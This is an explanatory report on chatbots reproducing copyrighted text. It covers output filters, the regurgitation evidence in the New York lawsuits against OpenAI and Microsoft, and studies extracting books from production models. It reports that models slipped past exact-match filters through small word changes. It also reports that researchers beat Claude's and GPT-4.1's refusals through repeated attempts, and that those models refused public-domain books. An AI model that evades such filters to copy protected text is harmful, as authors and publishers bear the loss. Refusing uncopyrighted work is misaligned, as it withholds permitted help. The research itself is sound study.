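OpenAI's settings are not public, so these numbers are only illustrative. With 10 bits per listed sequence and 7 hash functions, about half the bits are 1, and the false-alarm rate p is about 0.8%. A 500-word reply contains 491 overlapping ten-word windows, so it would raise about four false alarms on average. Around 98% of replies of that length would raise at least one, so a chatbot that stopped at every match would be almost unusable.

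With 30 bits per sequence and 21 hash functions, about half the bits are still 1, but a false alarm now requires all 21 bits checked to be 1. The false alarm rate drops to about 5 in 10 million checks, which would affect roughly one 500-word reply in 3,700. The extra memory is modest, since a list of 100 million sequences would take up 375 megabytes instead of 125.

A provider could get the same false-alarm rate from the smaller filter by acting only on three matches in a row. The chance of three false alarms in a row is 0.8% cubed, again about 5 in 10 million. The filter would then catch only copied passages of at least 12 words, which is a minor limitation when the aim is to stop paragraphs.

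If a provider doubled the number of sequences in the 10-bit filter without enlarging it, perhaps after a wave of complaints, the false-alarm rate would rise from 0.8% to about 14%.

### What exact matching leaves out

A Bloom filter can't detect near matches, because changing one letter of a sequence produces completely different hashes. The software engineer Bhayani, in *Bloom Filter Emerged as Key Evidence in OpenAI Copyright Dispute*, guesses that OpenAI splits protected text into overlapping chunks of five to ten words, so that a partly reworded sentence still matches if any chunk is unchanged. That design would be sensible, but with ten-word chunks, a copy that changes every tenth word contains no intact chunk, and the MemFree experiments showed that models can get past a filter with changes of this kind.

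Shorter chunks would catch more near copies, but they would also catch more ordinary English. The risk of catching ordinary English is probably a better reason than computing cost for leaving most of the training data off the list. At 10 bits per sequence, a list of ten trillion sequences would need 12.5 terabytes, which is expensive but affordable for a company of OpenAI's size. However, the web contains a huge number of stock phrases, legal formulas and familiar quotations, and a filter that listed them all would constantly interrupt ChatGPT over real matches.

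The filter also can't cover an article that ChatGPT fetches from the web if the article is newer than the training data. For browsing, OpenAI describes a different safeguard, in which the model limits how many words from any one source appear in its answer. This limit doesn't require a list, so it can apply to new articles, but it relies on the model to follow it, whereas the Bloom filter is separate software.

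### Project Giraffe

The publishers' motion of 9 July 2026 contains the most detailed public account of how OpenAI studied regurgitation. News Plaintiffs (2026), a group that includes *The New York Times*, the *Daily News* and the technology publisher Ziff Davis, call this work Project Giraffe. They first saw the name in June 2024, in a list of search terms attached to an email. According to Law360's *Judge Seeks Clarity On OpenAI's 'Project Giraffe' For IP Suit*, a magistrate judge later ordered OpenAI to answer questions about the project.

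Most of the account comes from Vincent Monaco, who testified on OpenAI's behalf in January 2026. The court found Monaco ill-prepared and ordered a second session, held on 8 April. Sworn testimony by a company's own witness is good evidence, but nearly all of Monaco's words are redacted, so the public has to rely on a summary by opposing lawyers who want the judge to punish OpenAI.

| What the publishers report | What they base it on | What the redactions hide |
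|---|---|---|
| OpenAI began the work in May 2022, before it launched ChatGPT | Their own account, with a reference to Monaco's testimony | What OpenAI began doing, and Monaco's explanation |
| OpenAI created a filter that could block regurgitated copyrighted content | Their summary of the testimony | The word that describes the filter, and most of the details |
| OpenAI built tools to search its training data for the publishers' content | Their summary of the testimony | Monaco's description of the searches |
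| OpenAI "pruned" sets of *Times* content according to how likely the model was to regurgitate it | Their summary of the testimony, and two exhibits | Monaco's own words |
| OpenAI had collected 78 million ChatGPT conversations by June 2023 | Their summary of the testimony | Much of what OpenAI did with them |
| OpenAI ran evaluations in May and June 2023, and did further work in 2024 | Testimony and internal files | What OpenAI measured and what it found |
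| OpenAI took some step after the publishers sued | Testimony | The step itself |

OpenAI started with *Times* content, kept whatever had a "likelihood of regurgitation" and removed anything that scored below a threshold. This closely resembles OpenAI's description of how it built its Bloom filter. OpenAI says it "ran a series of internal tests" to find sequences more susceptible to regurgitation, then put those sequences in the index.

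The two accounts probably describe the same filter, although OpenAI doesn't use the name Project Giraffe when it explains the filter, and the readable parts of the motion don't mention a Bloom filter. Those parts also don't establish that OpenAI loaded the pruned *Times* content into the filter. OpenAI could have used that content to test whether its models had improved.

The dates suggest that OpenAI had more than one motive. If the publishers are right about May 2022, the work began before ChatGPT launched and more than a year and a half before the *Times* sued. OpenAI can fairly cite this as evidence that it wanted to prevent regurgitation from the start. But the evaluations of May and June 2023 came shortly after the *Times* wrote to OpenAI to object to its use of the newspaper's work. This timing suggests that the letter influenced what OpenAI tested, though OpenAI may have planned the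 tests anyway after ChatGPT's rapid growth.

What OpenAI changed after the lawsuits is unknown. In their passage about the filter, the publishers begin a sentence with "Specifically, after OpenAI was sued", and the rest is redacted. The sentence's position suggests that it is about the filter, but the readable text doesn't show whether OpenAI altered the list or did something else. Press summaries of OpenAI's reply cover its defence of its conduct in the lawsuit and don't mention the filter.

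### Risk, ownership or litigation

OpenAI could have filled the filter's list with text that its models are likely to repeat, text that is under copyright, or text whose owners have sued. It says it used the likelihood of repetition. The pruned datasets described by the publishers combine two of these rules, since OpenAI first selected the work of one newspaper and then kept the risky parts. The choice of rule has a large effect on whose text the filter covers:

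| Text | Likely to be repeated | Under copyright | Owner has sued | *Times* content, pruned by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Gettysburg Address | Listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| A much-quoted page of a novel whose author has never complained | Listed | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| A much-quoted paragraph from the *Times* | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| An obscure *Times* article that the model has not memorised | Not listed | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
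| An obscure article from a local paper that has never complained | Not listed | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Choosing passages by risk makes good technical sense, because there is no benefit in filtering passages the model can't reproduce, and every unnecessary entry uses memory or raises the false-alarm rate. It is also fairer to people without lawyers, since a novelist who has never heard of the filter gets the same protection as a newspaper with a large legal team.

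Taken literally, though, the rule would block much text that anyone may use. The passages a model is most likely to repeat include famous speeches, proverbs, prayers and software licences. If OpenAI's internal tests measured only repetition, they would have picked out such text along with popular copyrighted passages. ChatGPT can recite the names of the US states, so OpenAI presumably left some harmless text off the list or limited its tests to protected material. Either way, someone at the company had to make a judgement about ownership, which OpenAI's short description of the rule doesn't mention.

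The results also depend on which passages OpenAI tested. A thorough test would give the model the beginning of every passage in its training data and check whether it continues word for word. One trillion words contain ten billion passages of 100 words, so OpenAI would almost certainly have tested only a selection, and the *Times* datasets look like such a selection. A local newspaper's article could therefore be missing from the list because the model had not memorised it or because OpenAI had not tested it.

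The risk that a model will reproduce a given sequence also varies from one model to the next. Larger models generally memorise more, so GPT-4 might reproduce verbatim a passage that GPT-3.5 could not continue. OpenAI would need to repeat its tests for each new model, and preferably after any change in how it trains or instructs the model. The lawsuit covers seven models, and OpenAI describes one general procedure for all of them.

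Choosing which text to block by who owns it would avoid the need for tests, but it would be hard to do. Most text on the web is under copyright, including new blog posts and product reviews, and much of it has no reliable record of who owns it. News articles also quote other people, so if OpenAI listed every sequence in a report on a presidential speech, the filter would block the president's words as well as the reporter's.

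A list based on litigation would be much easier to compile, since plaintiffs have to identify their works. It would also need little storage. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million articles. If these average 800 words, a Bloom filter with 30 bits per ten-word sequence could hold all of them in about 32 gigabytes, so OpenAI could have protected the plaintiffs' entire archives. Such a list would reward those who sue. It might also make regurgitation look rarer in court than it was for everyone else, because the plaintiffs' experts would mainly search for the plaintiffs' own work.

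The readable evidence doesn't show that OpenAI built its list this way. In it, OpenAI describes a rule based on risk, and its opponents say the company paid particular attention to the *Times*. To find out how much that attention shaped the filter, an outsider would need to see the list or compare how the filter treats equally memorised passages from owners who had sued and owners who had not.

### The dispute over search tools

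The publishers described Project Giraffe to prove that OpenAI had misled the court about what it could search. They had asked the company to find their articles in its training data and in ChatGPT's conversation logs. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI said it did "not currently have tools to search [the training datasets] efficiently". In May 2025, Monaco declared in writing that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content and would have to design one.

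According to News Plaintiffs, Monaco's testimony in April 2026 contradicted these statements. They say Monaco acknowledged that OpenAI could search logs and had compiled sets of 78 million and 10 million conversations with identifying details removed. They also allege that, shortly after the *Times* sued, OpenAI searched its API logs for the examples of regurgitation in the newspaper's complaint. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the *Daily News*, who accused the company of "making misrepresentations" for two years.

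OpenAI rejects this account. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that the company called the motion an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent millions of dollars providing evidence. Mealey's' *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) says OpenAI argued that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were objecting to routine practices in a heavily contested case. Before the motion, OpenAI had told the court that Project Giraffe addressed a question closely related to the publishers' but different from it. It also said that the publishers had been able to inspect the 78 million conversations since April 2025.

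Some of OpenAI's statements may be accurate if read narrowly. The company told the court in early 2026 that it could not search "all its outputs for any training data", and a filter with a limited list can't do that. A Bloom filter would also be a poor tool for counting copies of particular articles, because it doesn't identify the source of a match. OpenAI would have to check each match against the original text. It would also first have had to decompress its older logs and remove personal details from them.

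These points are less convincing for the 78 million conversations that OpenAI had already prepared. At the lookup speed of the MemFree experiments, and assuming 1,000 words of replies per conversation, 100 cores could check the entire set against a Bloom filter in just over an hour. OpenAI would still need to build a list from the publishers' articles and examine the matches, but this is manageable because it had already built tools for similar purposes. The publishers' claim that OpenAI could have searched this set therefore seems plausible. The redactions make it impossible to judge from outside whether the company deliberately misled the court.

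The publishers want the judge to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations it eventually handed over, and to make it pay some of their legal costs. They also want the judge to find that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation of their work, and to tell the jury so. That finding would penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence, and it could decide a large part of the case without establishing how often ChatGPT reproduced an article.

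The motion was still undecided on 4 September, according to PPC Land. The publishers have put off asking for judgment against OpenAI over ChatGPT's outputs until the judge rules on the motion. Rijo (2026) reported on 2 November, in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, that the parties were also still waiting for a decision on the main questions in the lawsuit.

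### "A rare bug"

On 8 January 2024, twelve days after the *Times* sued, OpenAI published a blog post that called regurgitation "a rare bug". Metz (2024), in *OpenAI accuses New York Times of 'not telling the full story'*, covered the post under a headline that presented the phrase as an admission. The publishers now quote the phrase as an example of OpenAI reassuring the public while keeping its own analyses private.

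"Bug" is the less accurate word because it suggests a mistake that a programmer can find and correct. In its 2026 brief, OpenAI traces regurgitation to the normal training process. By the time of the blog post, the company had been removing duplicates for more than four years to limit regurgitation. If the publishers' dates are correct, it had also spent about 20 months on Project Giraffe. Regurgitation was a known side effect of training that OpenAI would have to keep managing with every new model.

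The word "rare" is easier to defend. Experts on both sides later found very few copies in the ChatGPT conversations they searched, though the publishers dispute that the sample was fair. The filter doesn't prove that copying was common, because a company may reasonably guard against a rare failure if each case could lead to a lawsuit. But the conversations had already passed through whatever safeguards OpenAI was running at the time, so they can show only how often copied text reached users. The models may have generated it much more often.

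## What ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot chat logs show

Experts in the New York lawsuits searched millions of conversations with ChatGPT and with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot (a different product from GitHub Copilot) for text from the plaintiffs' books and articles. They found very few copies. In separate tests, experts sent the models millions of prompts designed to make them reproduce such text, and got far more copies.

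### The counts and what they count

OpenAI writes in its brief against the news publishers that its expert found 24 verbatim copies of text from their articles in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, a rate of 0.00012%. The longest passages it mentions were 29 and 43 words. In its brief against the book authors, OpenAI writes that a search of the same conversations for text from their 212 books found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim passages. Twelve were 32 words or shorter, and the other two were 67 and 122 words.

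The plaintiffs' experts ran their own searches, including some for two smaller news plaintiffs, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. The book authors' expert, Shawn Shan, also examined 8.2 million Copilot conversations. Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that Shan found 24 Copilot responses with 30 words matching one of the books, and no matches for 202 of the 212 books.

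| Search | Conversations | Cases | Rate | Cases per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News in ChatGPT, OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 24 | 0.00012% | 12 |
| News in ChatGPT, *Times* and *Daily News* | Not given | Not given | 0.00011% | 11 |
| News in ChatGPT, Ziff Davis | Not given | Not given | 0.00002% | 2 |
| News in ChatGPT, Center for Investigative Reporting | Not given | Not given | 0.000008% | 0.8 |
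| News in ChatGPT, The Intercept | Not given | Not given | 0.000002% | 0.2 |
| Books in ChatGPT, OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 14 | 0.00007% | 7 |
| Books in ChatGPT, authors' expert | 108 million | 31 | 0.00003% | 3 |
| Books in Copilot, authors' expert | 8.2 million | 24 | 0.00029% | 29 |

Some of the publishers' rates must come from a larger set than the 20 million conversations. The Intercept's rate would mean less than half a conversation in 20 million, but it fits two cases in 108 million. PPC Land reports that the experts on both sides identified 68 alleged copies of news text in a pool of 108 million.

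All these rates are shares of conversations. The 20 million conversations contained 95 million replies, so the rate for books would be about a fifth as high per reply. Conversations are the better unit because someone who receives a copied page still has it, however many other replies the chat contains.

The experts counted only text from works in the lawsuits. If ChatGPT recited a page by a novelist who hadn't sued, they counted that conversation as free of copying. The rates therefore underestimate how often ChatGPT repeats any copyrighted text. But scaling them up in proportion to the number of books in the world would be wrong, because the plaintiffs include some of the most widely quoted living authors.

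News Plaintiffs write that OpenAI has compressed tens of billions of consumer conversations for storage. Even at a rate of 12 cases per 10 million, every 10 billion conversations would include about 12,000 with a copied news passage, usually no longer than a sentence or two.

The rate for books in Copilot is about ten times the rate reported for ChatGPT, which is too large a difference to be due to chance. Copilot can search the web, so some of the matching text may have come from a page it retrieved. Users may also have asked the two products for different things, or the searches for matching text may have used different rules.

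### How the sample was drawn

The publishers asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost and offered 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that OpenAI later proposed to search these itself and hand over only the relevant ones, but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. OpenAI (2025) argued that the disclosure was out of proportion to the case and that the court had played down users' privacy. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. His decision made it possible to calculate a rate of copying, because the relevant conversations alone would have provided a count of copies without the full sample to divide it by.

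In their motion to have OpenAI punished, News Plaintiffs allege that the company then spoiled the sample by deleting about 5% of the selected conversations, over a million, and replacing them with others. OpenAI replaced another 731,402, or 3.7% of the sample, because of what it called a processing error. The plaintiffs put the total at 10%, or over two million conversations, although the two percentages add up to only about 8.7%.

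The replacements are very unlikely to have hidden a high rate of copied news text. Suppose OpenAI had lost two million conversations in which copied news text was 100 times as frequent as in the rest. Those conversations would have contained about 240 cases. The overall rate would then have been about 0.0013%, which is ten times the reported figure but still only one conversation in 75,000.

The redactions may have affected the counts more. OpenAI used an AI tool to remove personal details, and the version it delivered in December 2025 contained over 19 billion redactions. Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence, but the publishers say that many of their names and web domains remained hidden.

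Redactions can make a copy harder to find. If the tool removes a person's name from the middle of a 40-word passage, two runs of about 20 words remain, and a search for 30 consecutive matching words will miss both. News articles contain many names, so this could have considerably lowered the counts for news unless the experts' software allowed for gaps.

The publishers' expert also concluded that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved web pages. This shortage matters less for measuring memorisation than for measuring how often ChatGPT gives readers a publisher's articles. On 28 May 2026, after most of the evidence was in, OpenAI produced another set of conversations with retrieval.

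Some uses of OpenAI's models are missing from the sample. According to the publishers, OpenAI destroyed nearly all its API logs, as well as billions of conversations that users had deleted or held with the history setting turned off. OpenAI also said that it did not control its business customers' logs. The rates therefore describe conversations that consumers had and kept, not what developers received through the API, where the authors' expert obtained the longest copies.

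### Conversations from before the filter

Even a perfect sample would contain only text that OpenAI's output filter had let through. The 24 news cases would be all the copies the model had generated if the filter had caught none, but only 24 of 2,400 if it had caught 99%.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs that predate the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These appear to be the 78 million and 10 million conversations that OpenAI had assembled for Project Giraffe. With the sample of 20 million, they total 108 million, the size of the pool in which the authors' expert found 31 copies.

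OpenAI reports one figure for the whole pool, not a separate rate for the earlier conversations. But if the pool does consist of these three sets, the totals put an upper limit on the earlier rate. If all 31 book passages came from the 88 million earlier conversations, the rate before the filter would be about 3.5 per 10 million. OpenAI's expert found 7 per 10 million in the later sample. If all 68 alleged news copies came from the earlier conversations, the news rate would be about 8 per 10 million, compared with 12 in the later sample.

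Nothing in these figures suggests that copying was much more common before the filter. The simplest explanation is that the models seldom began a long copy in ordinary conversations, so the filter had little to stop. But OpenAI says the authors' expert used a different method from its own, and a stricter matching rule would produce a lower count. The earlier conversations also contain no retrieval data, whereas some copies in the later sample may have come from web pages. OpenAI also introduced larger models over time, which tend to memorise more, so the filter may have prevented a rise in copying.

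A proper before-and-after comparison would need:

- the date on which OpenAI turned on the filter in ChatGPT, and the model behind each conversation;
- one matching rule and one list of works for both periods;
- a way to exclude retrieved text and text that the user had pasted in;
- an adjustment for changes in refusal training between the two periods.

The sample of 20 million conversations might allow a rough version of this comparison. If it covers the period the publishers originally requested, it includes months before and after OpenAI introduced the filter, with the same redactions applied to both. But it contains too few copies to detect a moderate effect. Suppose half the conversations came from each period and the 24 news cases were split 16 to 8. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

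OpenAI could get a much clearer answer by sending the old prompts to the same model with the filter on and with it off, repeating each prompt several times because the model's replies vary. The difference would then be due to the filter, whereas a comparison of old logs mixes the filter's effect with everything else that changed.

### What deliberate tests measure

Shan also sent OpenAI's models about 5.3 million prompts through the API, nearly all containing a passage from one of the authors' books and an instruction to continue it word for word. Microsoft says that these passages were hundreds of words long and that Shan looked for matches of at least 30 words. OpenAI puts his success rate at 0.53%, or about 28,000 prompts, though many of them may have produced the same passages. Only three excerpts were longer than 300 words. All three came from George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*,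 and the longest was the 1,899-word passage.

Experts for the *Times*, the *Daily News* and Ziff Davis ran more than 250 million prompts, some on unreleased OpenAI models. According to OpenAI, they obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of these publishers' articles, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each. But 2.6% of the *Times*'s six million articles would be about 157,000, so the models may have memorised at least a sentence or so from many articles.

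OpenAI's expert ran two smaller tests. One used more than 9,400 prompts designed to make ChatGPT copy 19 articles, one from each of the publishers' outlets, and it reproduced an average of 2.3% of their text. The other used prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles, and none of the more than 68,000 replies contained a copy.

Even if the second result is right and none of the 710 random articles can be regurgitated, the true share could be as high as about 0.4% (3 divided by 710, a standard approximation for the upper limit at 95% confidence). That is around 45,000 of the 10.8 million articles in the lawsuits. OpenAI also argues that there is no evidence it trained on about 4.5 million of those articles. If it did not train on them and the 710 came from the full list, ChatGPT could have memorised roughly four in ten of the 710 only from other pages that quoted them.

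Microsoft objects that Shan already had the text he was trying to extract. This is a good argument against using his results to measure lost book sales, because a reader who can type in several hundred words of *A Game of Thrones* probably has the book. But the test can still show what the models had memorised, which a provider needs to know to decide which passages to put in a filter. To find out how often ChatGPT gives its articles to readers, a publisher needs the logs.

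Shan's success rate was more than 7,000 times the rate for books in OpenAI's sample. He changed the product, the settings and the prompts at the same time, and the prompts may explain most of the difference, so the ratio doesn't measure how many copies ChatGPT's safeguards stopped.

### Conversations that asked for a text

Most people who use ChatGPT want help with an email, a recipe or some homework. Including their conversations makes the rate of copying very low, but that rate is a poor guide to what happens when someone asks for an article or a page of a novel. The rate for such requests should be calculated only from conversations that include one.

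The number of these conversations is unknown. The following table shows how much it matters, assuming that every copy in the 20 million conversations came in response to such a request:

| Share of conversations asking for a plaintiff's text | Number in 20 million | Rate for news (24 copies) | Rate for books (14 copies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 20,000,000 | 0.00012% | 0.00007% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.12% | 0.07% |
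| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 12% | 7% |

OpenAI says that people don't use ChatGPT to reproduce old news articles and that its models refuse such requests. If such requests are rare, the correct row is near the bottom of the table, and refusals fail more often than the headline rate suggests. If many people make them, refusals work well, but there is more demand for copies than OpenAI acknowledges. The headline rate is consistent with either case, but the logs could show which is true.

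Some evidence suggests that the copies appeared in conversations about the works. PPC Land reports that OpenAI's expert concluded the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68 alleged cases involving news. The user may have named the article, or ChatGPT may have cited it. In the other five, the user could have received someone else's sentences without realising it.

Counting the requests in the current sample would be difficult. An expert would naturally start by searching for the newspapers' names and web addresses, but the publishers say OpenAI's redactions still hide these and other details. Reading conversations at random would be slow, since at a rate of one request per 10,000 conversations, an expert would have to read a million to find about 100 requests.

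### A check on open models

Researchers studying open models can separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the product by varying one and keeping the other fixed. Barmina and colleagues did this with three open models, two with 7 billion weights and one, OLMo 3, with 32 billion. They tested one of the smaller models against two sets of training data, which made four combinations of model and data. For each combination, they collected 10,000 outputs under each of five kinds of prompt, 200,000 in total.

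The researchers removed any ordinary sentence that already appeared in the training data, so that no prompt would happen to be the opening of a memorised text. For OLMo 3, this excluded 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences. The table shows how many outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text in four of the five settings. In the fifth, where the prompt was a single common word, the results were closer to those with no prompt.

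| Prompt | Outputs with a long copy |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence from an unseen source similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

The first three rows support OpenAI's argument that forced extraction exaggerates what ordinary users see. With the same models and training data, long copies were at least ten times as common when the prompt was the beginning of a training document as when it was an everyday sentence. Sentences closer to the training data also produced more copies, so someone discussing the subject of a memorised article may be more likely to receive part of it than someone asking for a recipe.

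Barmina and colleagues express the comparison as a propensity score, p / (p + c). p is the amount of copying under a prompt not designed to cause it, and c is the amount when the prompt is the beginning of a training document. A score of 0.5 means that both kinds of prompt produce the same amount. For near-verbatim text, the scores were between 0.02 and 0.20 for the two kinds of sentence, but reached 0.74 for OLMo 3 with no prompt, so prompting with training text does not always produce the most copying. The score doesn't show how much copying there is, since p = 1% and c = 9% give the same 0.1 as p = 0.001% and c = 0.009%.

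A persistent user could also get more copied text than single replies show. When the models answered each everyday sentence ten times, 3.3% to 7.2% of the sentences led to a long copy at least once. When the prompt was the beginning of a training document, the models continued that document correctly in only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs, and most of the long copies came from other documents. An expert who looks only for the next lines of a chosen book would miss these copies, and the searches in the lawsuits would miss any from works outside the case.

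The 0.4% for everyday sentences and ChatGPT's 0.00012% are not comparable, so the difference between them can't be attributed to OpenAI's filter. Barmina and colleagues counted copies of anything in the training data, including licences and Bible passages, while OpenAI's expert counted only copies of the publishers' articles. The models Barmina and colleagues tested were also not finished chatbots, and they warn that the further training a chatbot receives could increase or reduce copying.

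They also did not test prompts that give a document's title or author without quoting it, and they leave this for future work. Ordinary readers looking for a particular article or book are most likely to use prompts of this kind.

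## Four chatbots asked for the same books

Evidence from lawsuits covers each company separately, with different works and tests. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to obtain the same books from four companies' models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They recovered nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude but only part of its first chapter from GPT-4.1. Their study comes closest to comparing the providers, but they warn against using it as a ranking.

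### The books and the requests

Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, the researchers used the companies' APIs to test the chatbots on thirteen books. Eleven are under copyright in the United States, including *1984*, *The Hobbit*, *Beloved* and *The Hunger Games*. The other two, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, are in the public domain there.

The researchers picked most of these books because Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised them. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Lemley, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest open models do not memorise most books, but that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely. The thirteen books were therefore likely to have been memorised by other models too, and the results are little evidence about an average novel.

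The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. If the reply was close enough to the real text, they kept asking for more, sometimes hundreds of times, without supplying any more of the book. Gemini and Grok complied at once. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, but the researchers overcame the refusals, usually after many more attempts with GPT-4.1 than with Claude.

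As a check, the researchers also tried *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training data of all four models ended. None of the models could continue it. All four also failed on *The Duchess War*, a romance from 2012. Gemini and Grok didn't refuse that request, so they had probably not memorised the opening.

### Near-verbatim recall

A test that counts only exact copies misses near copies of prose, as it does with code. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. An older Llama model had a 14% chance of continuing one passage exactly, and a 36% chance of producing either the exact text or one of two slightly altered versions.

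Ahmed and colleagues measured near-verbatim recall, the share of a book that a model reproduces in long, ordered, almost word-for-word blocks. Suppose that this is a complete book of 30 words:

> The lighthouse keeper counted the boats each evening and wrote the number in a green book. One night the number was wrong, so she lit the lamp and counted again.

A model writes:

> The lighthouse keeper counted the boats every evening and wrote the number in a green book. One night a boat was missing, so she lit the lamp and waited.

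The real limits are too large for a text this short, so this example joins matching blocks that are one word apart and then discards any block shorter than ten words.

1. The software finds the runs of words that match exactly and in the same order. They contain 6, 11, 1 and 6 words.
2. The first two runs are separated only by "each", which the model changed to "every". The software joins them into a block of 17 words and doesn't count the changed word.
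3. It also joins "was" to "so she lit the lamp and", which makes a block of 7 words. Two changed words separate this block from the longer one, so they stay apart.
4. It discards the 7-word block as too short and divides the remaining 17 words by the length of the book. Near-verbatim recall is 17/30, or 57%.

The model copied 24 of the 30 words, so the measure is deliberately strict. For real books, the software first joins blocks up to two words apart and drops those under 20 words. It then joins blocks up to ten words apart and drops everything under 100 words, so any remaining match is too long to be a coincidence. The gaps between joined blocks must also be about the same length in both texts.

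The measure suits novels much better than short texts. A model that recited a 90-word poem perfectly would score zero, as would most of the book passages that experts found in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The measure also doesn't count close imitation. When given the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote about 4,200 words using the novel's characters and events, but almost none of it counted as copied.

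### What the models reproduced

The table shows near-verbatim recall for seven of the books, as a percentage of the whole book.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 95.8 | 76.8 | 70.3 | 4.0 |
| *1984* | 95.5 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5 | 9.4 | 14.8 | No result |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
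| *The Hobbit* | 70.2 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Failed at the opening |

The Harry Potter figures are the researchers' headline numbers. Their detailed results are slightly lower (92.3% for Claude and 74.0% for Gemini, for example), but this doesn't change the conclusions.

A small percentage of a novel can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% of Harry Potter that GPT-4.1 reproduced is about 3,200 words. Gemini reproduced the longest single block, 9,070 words of the same book, almost unchanged.

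The amount of text that each model wrote helps to show whether a low score comes from weak memorisation or from a safeguard:

| Model and book | Words written | Words counted as copied | Copied share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, *The Hobbit* | 5,721 | 4,921 | 86% |
| GPT-4.1, Harry Potter | 4,315 | 3,182 | 74% |
| Claude, *Catch-22* | 74,597 | 243 | 0.3% |
| Grok, *Beloved* | 26,454 | 0 | 0% |

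Claude wrote a short novel's worth of text after the opening of *Catch-22*, but hardly any of it was Joseph Heller's. No safeguard stopped it, so it probably could not recite the book from that starting point. GPT-4.1 copied Harry Potter closely until the end of the first chapter, where it refused to continue. Its score reflects how early it stopped, and it may have memorised much more. Gemini's output for *The Hobbit* was also short and mostly copied. It may have been short because Google's API sometimes returns an empty reply when it detects recitation.

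### Why the scores do not rank the providers

Ahmed and colleagues wanted to find out whether anyone could extract a long book from a commercial model, so they adjusted each model's settings to get as much text as possible. The maximum reply length and the number of requests differed between models. In the Harry Potter runs, Claude answered 480 requests to continue, Gemini 171, Grok 52 and GPT-4.1 31. The researchers mainly reported the single run that recovered the most text.

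The researchers chose Gemini's settings by trying nine combinations on Harry Potter and keeping the one that recovered the most text. Other combinations sometimes recovered more of the other books, so the tuning may partly explain the gap between Gemini's score for Harry Potter and its scores for the other books. Some of Grok's runs ended because xAI's server returned an error. These errors lower Grok's scores as refusals would, but they have nothing to do with copyright.

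GPT-4.1's scores are especially sensitive to the procedure, so a failed attempt with one procedure proves little. Its refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers recovered more text when they made a more intensive effort and supplied more of each book. The authors' expert in the New York lawsuit, who supplied long passages, also got far more of *A Game of Thrones* from OpenAI's older models than Ahmed and colleagues got from GPT-4.1 with only the opening.

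A fair ranking would need randomly selected books, the same number of requests for every model and several runs of each test. It would also need to cover the companies' own apps, which may have safeguards that the APIs lack. The scores are better for comparing books within one model, since the researchers kept most settings the same from book to book. Claude's scores of 95.5% for *1984* and 0.1% for *Catch-22* reflect a real difference in what it reproduced.

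The companies' models differed most clearly in their responses to the opening request. Gemini and Grok continued a copyrighted novel when asked directly, but Claude and GPT-4.1 did not. Even this difference applies only to the versions and wording tested.

### Books that anyone may copy

*Frankenstein* (1818) and *The Great Gatsby* (1925) are both out of copyright, but neither Claude nor GPT-4.1 continued them at the first request. The researchers needed 43 attempts to get Claude to continue *Frankenstein* and 6 for *Gatsby*. With GPT-4.1 they needed 24 and 5. GPT-4.1 later refused to go on with *Frankenstein*, just as it did with the copyrighted books it had begun. If the safeguards followed copyright status, both models should have continued these books immediately. They seem to have reacted instead to the form of the request, which was for the exact text of a literary work.

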